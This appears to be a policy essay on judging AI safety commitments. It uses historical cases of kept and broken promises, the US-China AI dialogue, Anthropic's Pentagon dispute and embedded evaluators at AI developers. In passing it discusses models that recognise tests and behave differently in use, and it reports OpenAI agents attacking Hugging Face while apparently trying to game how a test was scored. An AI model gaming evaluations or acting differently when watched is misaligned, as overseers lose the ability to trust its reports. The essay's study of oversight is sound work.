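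But China didn't choose this dependence to reassure anyone, and it is trying hard to end it. Huawei now links up to 8,192 of its chips into a single system to make up for the weakness of each one. China would want to be free of a supplier that could cut it off whether its intentions were friendly or hostile, so neither the dependence nor the effort to end it reveals much about those intentions.

Economic integration could still give the United States leverage, but only if its treatment of Chinese companies depended on how they behaved. The United States already restricts chip sales and lists many Chinese companies as security risks. If these restrictions stay in place whatever China does about safety, they give Chinese developers no reason to keep a safety promise. Yoder notes that a threat works only when it comes with a believable assurance that compliance will avoid the penalty. Chinese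 participants told Graylin that they doubted the United States would honour an agreement.

Graylin suggests removing a few less sensitive companies from the lists on a trial basis, in return for steps by China that outsiders could check. The United States could relist them if China didn't take those steps. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls will change its calculations. These positions are closer than they sound, because pressure can change China's behaviour only if the United States is willing to ease it in return.

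State support may also make some developers less dependent on their customers. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and that investors expect the state to guarantee its success. A company in that position would lose much less from a commercial boycott than Anthropic would, though it would risk more by displeasing the government.

### The United States under the same test

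American promises should face the same questions as Chinese ones, and so far the United States has promised little. In November 2026 President Trump said the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's term for AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that in the same remarks he called the technology "almost completely good" but said that "we have to be careful". His government has openly said it won't slow AI down, so it can't be accused of breaking a promise to do so, but its talk of safety is no reason to expect it to restrain its own companies.

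American policy on AI safety has also changed quickly. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former official recalls that the Biden administration pressed a reluctant China to discuss AI safety, and that the Trump administration then began by dismissing it entirely. By 2026 the Trump administration was setting up its own talks. These reversals illustrate the type shift problem and give China reason to doubt that an American assurance would survive the next election.

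Trade would probably do little to enforce such an assurance. American companies that wanted access to the Chinese market might object if their government broke its word, but export controls have already closed part of that market. Voters are unlikely to enforce it either. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances to other countries than for backing down from threats, or didn't punish them at all. Allies that depend on the United States for their security could complain, but they could hardly leave the alliance.

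### The dialogue of 2026

The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) judge in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that it stalled. Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for two years, until the two sides agreed to resume them during Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks among the visit's most important achievements, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

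In September the US and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. On 10 November Bessent said each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik).

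Joining these talks is weak evidence that either government is willing to restrain itself. A country that intended to race as fast as possible would still want to know whether a strange cyberattack came from an escaped AI agent or an enemy, and to learn how its rival tests models. Yoder similarly distinguishes joining an international institution, which even a hostile state may do, from contributing to one at a sacrifice.

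The talks can still be useful. A warning channel helps both sides without requiring either to give anything up, so each has a selfish reason to keep using it. It could prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war, even between governments that would never agree to slow down.

Trade and AI safety are on the same diplomatic agenda but are only weakly linked. According to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, a new trade council will select $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction for lower tariffs. Bessent said that Washington wanted to reduce risks without cutting trade ties. But the United States still restricts advanced chips, and by October China had introduced its own AI export controls. The two countries are therefore protecting ordinary trade while restricting the trade that matters most to AI developers. Neither seems likely to give up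 lower tariffs on ordinary goods in response to the other skipping a safety test.

It isn't obvious that the United States and China should link their AI safety talks more closely to trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay a modest exchange of technical best practices that excludes export controls. Kimmel warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past discussions have broken down over unrelated disputes. A quarrel over tariffs could easily end a dialogue that depended on them. But if the two countries keep the subjects apart, neither has anything economic to lose by ignoring what it has agreed to.

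Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying, more generally, that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Without a shared text, either government could later describe its promise more narrowly, and a trading partner that wanted to punish a breach would first have to prove it.

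## What happened to earlier safety promises about dangerous technologies?

States and companies made written promises about dangerous technologies long before AI, and some of those promises have records going back decades. The four below were all made by technically capable parties. Putting a promise in writing makes a breach easier to prove, but someone still has to find the breach. Outsiders had almost no way to check one of these promises, while under another, foreign inspectors lived beside a missile factory.

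### The Soviet biological weapons programme

States that join the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official text. The convention has no inspection system. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

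In April 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories. It led the largest known biological weapons programme and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Its scientists engineered microbes to resist antibiotics. A centre at Obolensk, near Moscow, had at least forty fermentation tanks, each two storeys tall.

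The United States had started its own biological weapons programme in 1943 and ended it in 1969. Both superpowers had the skill to make these weapons, and both made the same promise. The Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale, which nobody could have predicted from the quality of its microbiology.

The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody could settle the question without visiting the city. In 1992 one of those scientists, the biologist Matthew Meselson, took a team there. They found that nearly all the victims they could trace had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

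Most of what outsiders know about the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist, defected to Britain in 1989 and said the programme was ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, confirmed Pasechnik's account after moving to the United States in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

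Brief visits were less decisive. In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that was hard to explain by civilian research, but their hosts denied everything. A Soviet return visit to the United States that December had a clearer result. Alibek, one of the visitors, later wrote that he had expected to find a secret American programme. The abandoned sites he saw convinced him that there wasn't one, so access helped the United States prove that it had kept its word.

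### Missiles that inspectors could count

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres by June 1991.

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors checked them on site. They then watched crews destroy the missiles, and could return to listed sites at short notice. Each country also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile that partly resembled a banned one, so the Americans measured and scanned what left the factory.

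By the deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. While Soviet crews were blowing up missiles in front of American inspectors, Biopreparat was still developing weapons that the Soviet government had promised not to make. The same state, under the same leader, kept one promise and broke another, which is hard to explain by its general honesty or technical ability.

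Inspection is an obvious explanation for the difference between the treaties, but there are others. The missile treaty also removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, so Gorbachev got something valuable in return. A government that intends to comply also has less to fear from inspectors, so it is more likely to let them in. Soviet leaders' intentions when they agreed to each treaty may therefore explain some of the difference.

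The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia, which had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations, of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials later identified it as the 9M729. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to the United States, Russia developed the banned weapon through tests that could each look legal, firing the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then over shorter distances from a mobile one.

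Russia denied the charge and argued that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles too. In January 2019 it displayed what it said was the 9M729 and gave its range as 480 kilometres, which visitors could not verify by looking at the missile. The United States left the treaty that August. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the missile at their country, once over a distance of more than 1,200 kilometres, which, if true, means Russia's stated range was false.

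The first inspectors might not have caught this breach even if they had stayed, because they could visit only listed sites. American intelligence agencies found it by other means and kept much of their evidence secret, so for years the public had little more than the two governments' conflicting claims. The dispute is also an example of the type shift problem. Gorbachev accepted the treaty, but later Russian leaders came to see it as a burden. In 2007 President Vladimir Putin complained that Russia's neighbours were building kinds of missiles that Russia could not have.

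### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of the public with a favourable view of the American chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that required all members to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together covered more than 100 management practices.

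The members promised continuous improvement, but the codes set no pollution limits. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

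*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The comparison was possible because the government already required plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had joined the programme.

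King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, so they probably had more money and expertise for cutting pollution than most. They also polluted more than comparable companies. After 1990 their scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than those of non-members. That difference is about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes.

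The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company with its own past. This was a weak test because few companies joined or left the programme during the period. The study is therefore only slight evidence that the programme made its members worse, but better evidence that they didn't improve faster than other companies.

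King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. The table shows how much the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1990, in percentage points. The figures for members combine two of the study's estimates.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, basic model | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Companies, fixed effects | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants, basic model | 13.1 | 5.7 |
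| Plants, fixed effects | 19.3 | 10.7 |

Members' pace of improvement hardly changed when measured by company, and when measured by plant it increased about half as much as non-members' did. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing critics' attention to companies that stayed out. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have pointed to real progress even if the programme had caused none of it.

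### Later studies of Responsible Care

The most serious criticism of the study is that companies chose whether to join. Dirty companies might have joined because they needed help, or clean ones because joining required little extra work, and either would distort the comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

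One of their methods used the pressure a company faced at its other plants. Local politics in New Jersey might make a company more likely to join the programme but shouldn't directly affect how much its Louisiana plant pollutes, so any change in pollution there is more likely to come from membership. Using this method, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year across the sample, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of progress. An earlier draft of the paper found increases of only 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

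The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated fall was only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, or about 15 per cent if the starting rate was the same. One possible reason for the contrast is that an explosion is expensive for the company and very hard to hide, while pollution mostly harms other people.

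The association later added outside certifiers and made certification compulsory from 2005, but this apparently changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

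These results suggest that bringing in an outsider is not enough. A likely explanation is that the certifiers checked the wrong thing. If a code requires a company to have a pollution programme, a certifier can confirm that the company has one without checking whether pollution has fallen.

Responsible Care did seem to help the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other companies after the industry set up the programme. Outsiders were apparently more willing to believe that the other companies were different from the one that had the accident. They may have been partly right about accidents, but the pollution data give little support to the broader belief that members had become more responsible. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that a defender of the programme answered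 the criticism partly by pointing out that a world summit had just recognised it as a leading initiative, which was evidence of its reputation but not of its members' emissions.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where a similar industry body worked alongside a strong government regulator. The body twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge each company. The chemical industry's certifiers were outsiders, but the programme depended mainly on the association to act on their findings.

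### Volkswagen's diesel cars

To sell a diesel car in the United States, Volkswagen had to certify that the car met federal limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The company was one of the world's most capable manufacturers and was competing to become the largest, according to MarkLines' *VW and Diesel Emission Crisis (Part 1)*. Regulators checked its cars in a laboratory, using a driving pattern that every manufacturer knew in advance.

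The researchers exposed the cheating by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had found high emissions from diesel cars in Europe and thought weaker European tests were to blame. To show European lawmakers that the same kinds of car ran cleanly under stricter American rules, it hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three cars on American roads with portable equipment. The contract was worth about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on the tests.

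ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that the first car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and the second 5 to 20 times. The third mostly stayed within the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads. The engineers then had the first two cars tested in a California government laboratory, and both passed easily. The first emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre there, about half the limit, so it emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road.

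The summary did not name the makes, but Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* later identified the first two as a Volkswagen Jetta and Passat and the third as a BMW.

High emissions on the road can have causes other than cheating. IIASA (2017), an international research institute, lists poor maintenance, broken equipment and the way a manufacturer sets up an engine. Volkswagen used this uncertainty after the engineers submitted their report in May 2014, blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December it began a voluntary recall. California's regulators tested the cars again and found that emissions were still too high. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve Volkswagen's next diesel models without a proper explanation.

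On 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device", according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the device was software that cut emissions only during official tests. About 482,000 cars in the United States were affected, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. The road tests that led to the discovery had cost about 14 cents per affected car.

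### What outsiders could learn from skill, reputation and access

Both those who kept their promises and those who broke them had technical skill. Soviet engineers could build missiles and dismantle them on schedule. Soviet biologists made weapons in buildings where they could have made vaccines. Volkswagen needed good engineers both to meet the emissions limit in the laboratory and to program the car to recognise when it was being tested there. Their skill made the cheating harder to detect, so better engineering would have been a reason for outsiders to test more carefully.

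Cars with and without rigged software would both pass the laboratory test, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was close to 1, however accurate the instruments were. Driving a car on an ordinary road revealed the difference because the rigged software wasn't designed for that test. Certifiers in the chemical industry had the same weakness as the laboratory if they looked mainly at management systems that both good and bad companies could set up.

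Reputation was a much less reliable guide. Volkswagen's reputation protected it until someone measured its cars' exhaust. Respected scientists took the Soviet explanation of the anthrax outbreak seriously for years, and changed their minds only after visiting the city. Chemical companies improved their reputation through a programme that, in most of the studies, had no effect on pollution or made it worse. The accident figures suggest that a reputation can be accurate, but the people who relied on one in these cases could not tell whether it was.

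Access worked best when outsiders could also act on what they found. Volkswagen spent more than a year explaining away the road tests, and confessed only when regulators threatened to keep its new cars off the market. The Soviet Union allowed missile inspections partly because the Americans would otherwise have kept their missiles. By contrast, the Western experts who toured Biopreparat in 1991 could see that something was wrong but couldn't make their hosts admit it.

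Outsiders also depended heavily on insiders. Without Pasechnik and Alibek, who exposed the Soviet programme after helping to build it, Western governments might have gone on underestimating it for years. An AI developer's employees could likewise expose what they helped to build.

### How far four cases can be trusted

These cases are famous, well documented and useful for comparing different kinds of check, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often capable actors keep their promises. Someone defending reputation as a reason for trust could choose other cases, in which companies kept unpopular promises for decades without anyone watching, though few historians would study such cases.

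Exposed breaches are also easier to study than kept promises or successful cheating. If Pasechnik had stayed in Leningrad, the Soviet Union might now be remembered as a state that had probably complied. There could be many hidden breaches. A later ICCT analysis of European diesel cars from many manufacturers found suspicious emissions in at least 77 per cent of tests and vehicle averages. The ICCT, which set the threshold for suspicion itself, treats such results as a sign that a banned defeat device was likely. If the ICCT is right, Volkswagen differed from other manufacturers mainly in that it was caught.

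The chemical study is less prone to this problem because King and Lenox compared members with non-members across the whole industry instead of starting from a scandal. They could do this only because a law required every plant to report the same numbers. No equivalent record exists for AI developers' security or internal tests, so nobody can yet do a similar study of their safety commitments.

Inspectors also have less to count with AI than with missiles. A missile is several metres long, is built in a factory that satellites can photograph, and can't be used again once destroyed. A developer can copy a model's weights onto ordinary storage, delete the original in front of an inspector, and keep using the copy. Inspectors could count the specialised chips that developers use for training, but the same chips run both harmless and dangerous models. In that respect AI is closer to biology, where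 a fermentation tank can produce either a vaccine or a weapon.

The Volkswagen case applies better to AI models already on sale than to those a developer uses only internally, because outsiders can test models on sale without the developer's permission, much as outside engineers tested a Passat. Volkswagen's own engineers had to write the software that recognised the test, so someone had decided to cheat and could eventually confess. An AI model, however, may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the developer intending it. Outsiders could then find that a model behaves very differently in tests and in use, and still not know whether the developer had broken its word.

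## What evidence can justify trust in a commitment?

Outsiders can't observe a developer's intentions, and even its leaders may not know what they would do if keeping a promise threatened the company. Their successors may also decide differently. Outsiders therefore have to judge a commitment by what the developer has done, what it has given up, how much access it gives to people who might embarrass it, and what it would lose by breaking its word.

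Some evidence helps show what kind of developer made the commitment. Other evidence shows that the developer expects to be caught if it breaks its promise, and to lose more than it would gain. Its character then matters less, because it has a reason to keep the promise whatever its leaders are like.

### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET applied ideas from international relations to AI. By their definition, a statement or act is a costly signal if the sender will pay a price for failing to follow through. They describe four kinds:

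| Kind of signal | When the developer pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test its models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | Building facilities for testing models |
| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as the arrangement lasts | Continuing verification, or accounting for how it uses its chips |
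| Reducible costs | At the start, though its later conduct can recover some of the cost | Making models whose workings people can interpret |

A public promise can restrain even a developer with bad intentions, but only if the audience punishes the developer for breaking it. Anthropic's revenue kept growing after it withdrew its unconditional pause commitment in February 2026.

Sunk costs reveal less about intentions. A testing laboratory costs the same to build whether the company plans to act on its results or ignore them. The laboratory makes the company more able to keep its promises, so it is better evidence of competence than of intentions.

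Installment costs depend on how long the developer keeps paying. Suppose outside verification costs it 1 unit a month. A developer that keeps the verifiers for two years pays 24 units, while one that plans to dismiss them after six months pays only 6. The first few payments are therefore weak evidence that the developer will keep its commitment. The arrangement is reassuring mainly because outsiders would notice if it ended.

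Reducible costs are the closest match to Spence's job-market model, in which education costs better workers less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer spends 10 on making a model easier to interpret. A developer that uses what it learns to fix faults before release saves 8, for a net cost of 2, while one that ignores what it learns loses the full 10. If a reputation for care is worth 5, only the first developer will spend the money. In practice, interpretability might also help a careless developer improve its product, which would narrow the difference in net cost.

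CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, and that openness can conflict with privacy and security.

### How language model releases sent signals

One of the study's three cases was the release of language models in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI published a system card, a document on a model's risks and testing, with GPT-4 in March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the card was useful to researchers but had largely failed to signal OpenAI's commitment to safety. The company had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and the rush that followed among its competitors drew far more attention.

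Anthropic, by contrast, had delayed Claude's release until another company released a similarly capable product. The study classed what Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and interpreted the delay as a sign that the company wanted to avoid frantic corner-cutting. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the study appeared, and Altman reportedly complained to her about its criticism of OpenAI.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have achieved less than it seemed to. Some critics suspect that people at OpenAI already knew how good Claude was and hurried to release ChatGPT partly for that reason. Even if the critics are right, Anthropic's decision to give up an early lead was evidence of what it wanted at the time. But that evidence was soon out of date, because Claude 3 took Anthropic to the frontier only a year after Claude's release.

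The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it was offering only to selected partners. Anthropic's document and conduct supported each other, unlike OpenAI's in 2023.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder test of the scheme because someone else imposed the consequences the company suffered. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

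When negotiations broke down in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and military contractors had to cut ties with it. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the dispute put at risk a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reported Anthropic's warning that the wider damage could reach billions of dollars.

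Anthropic had made it harder to back down by defending the two limits in public, since everyone would have noticed if it had dropped them. Doing so would still have avoided most of the damage, but Anthropic refused. A company that had adopted the limits only to look good would probably have given them up, so the refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic meant to keep these two limits. A surge in downloads later offset some of the loss, but the company could hardly have counted on that.

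The courts have since disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She inferred the government's motive from its conduct. Days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to make it supply its technology, and officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her conclusion that this conduct was inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

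In September an appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. Anthropic's restrictions had reassured part of the public but made the Pentagon trust the company less. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

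The refusal also covered less than many admirers may have assumed. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Anthropic hadn't broken a promise, because neither limit ruled out such work, but people who oppose that work have little reason to be reassured. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that the company adopt stronger safeguards for military use.

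Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons may also weaken as models improve. TechRadar reports that Anthropic objects to these weapons because today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely. A more reliable model could remove that objection, and Anthropic could then drop the limit without contradicting itself.

Anthropic replaced its unconditional pause commitment in the same week that the government blacklisted it. It kept its promise on military contracts while withdrawing the one on pausing, so its record on the first is a poor guide to what it would do about a dangerous model. It also had a stronger incentive to withdraw the pause commitment, because losing government business hurt Anthropic but a pause lasting years could have threatened its survival.

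### What makes a claim checkable

Miles Brundage and colleagues (2020) asked developers to make claims precise enough to be proved false, and proposed tools for checking those claims. The institutional tools included outside audits, rewards for finding faults and shared records of incidents. The technical tools included logs of how a developer built a system and precise measurements of the computing power it used.

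Precise wording alone doesn't justify trust in a commitment. Suppose a developer said it had given an outside team ten working days with the final version of a model before release. To confirm or deny this, the team would need to know whether the version it received was final and be free to say so if it wasn't.

Under current proposals for frontier AI audits, outside experts would check a developer's safety and security claims against confidential evidence. The four proposed audit levels range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

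Existing reviews fall well short of the highest level. METR says that Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for its 2025 review of the company's pilot risk report. METR also admitted that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game them. Such reviews are useful for catching an honest developer's mistakes but are least reliable when the developer is dishonest.

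METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the case in Anthropic's February 2026 report relied on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR had seen some of this material in other work but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

The reviewer's right to publish matters as much as its access. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had checked one of its reviews before publication and asked it to remove a passage comparing a paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR didn't change its conclusions, but the edit removed evidence of how OpenAI had responded to a safety recommendation to make its capability thresholds clearer. Readers know about the edit only because METR mentioned it in a note.

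### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators access much like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who see internal records and talk to staff could discover that a team had skipped a test or that executives had overruled a warning, which an outsider who sees only the finished model has little chance of finding.

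Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access to the company's internal systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

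Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. If Anthropic removed something important, readers would at least learn that the two disagreed.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also created a middle tier, in which evaluators receive more information and don't need approval. These rights followed hard bargaining. A Reuters report carried by NDTV says both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

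Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is hard to reconcile with this. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A harsh report might put Accenture's partnership at risk. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

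METR's team may also be too small. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. They could still find serious problems, but finding none would be only modest evidence that none existed.

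### A narrower arrangement at OpenAI

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements came a month after METR's team had started at Anthropic, so OpenAI's assessors have had much less time to find anything.

Each has a limited task:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores. A broader assessment of the company's monitoring is still under discussion.
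- Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

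This could be valuable research, but it isn't what Altman promised. Assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports this criticism and OpenAI's reply to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

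A more basic limitation is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers such checks the main job of an embedded evaluator. Even a perfect study of a model's behaviour would not show whether executives had followed the company's rules for releasing it.

Apollo Research has negotiated some protection against OpenAI's control of the evidence. If OpenAI employees tell Apollo something it can't establish independently, Apollo may publish it only with a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's right to explain its own limits as essential.

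Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals could discourage cooperation even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

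### What reviewers learned about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had already given outsiders some access after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, reviewed internal evidence of the agents' behaviour. METR's August report found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own servers.

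The review also had serious limits. The researchers had six days on site, two at first and the rest through later invitations. They had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' conclusions were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) uses these problems to argue that the investigation was incomplete. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral critic, but the reviewers themselves disclosed most of the problems.

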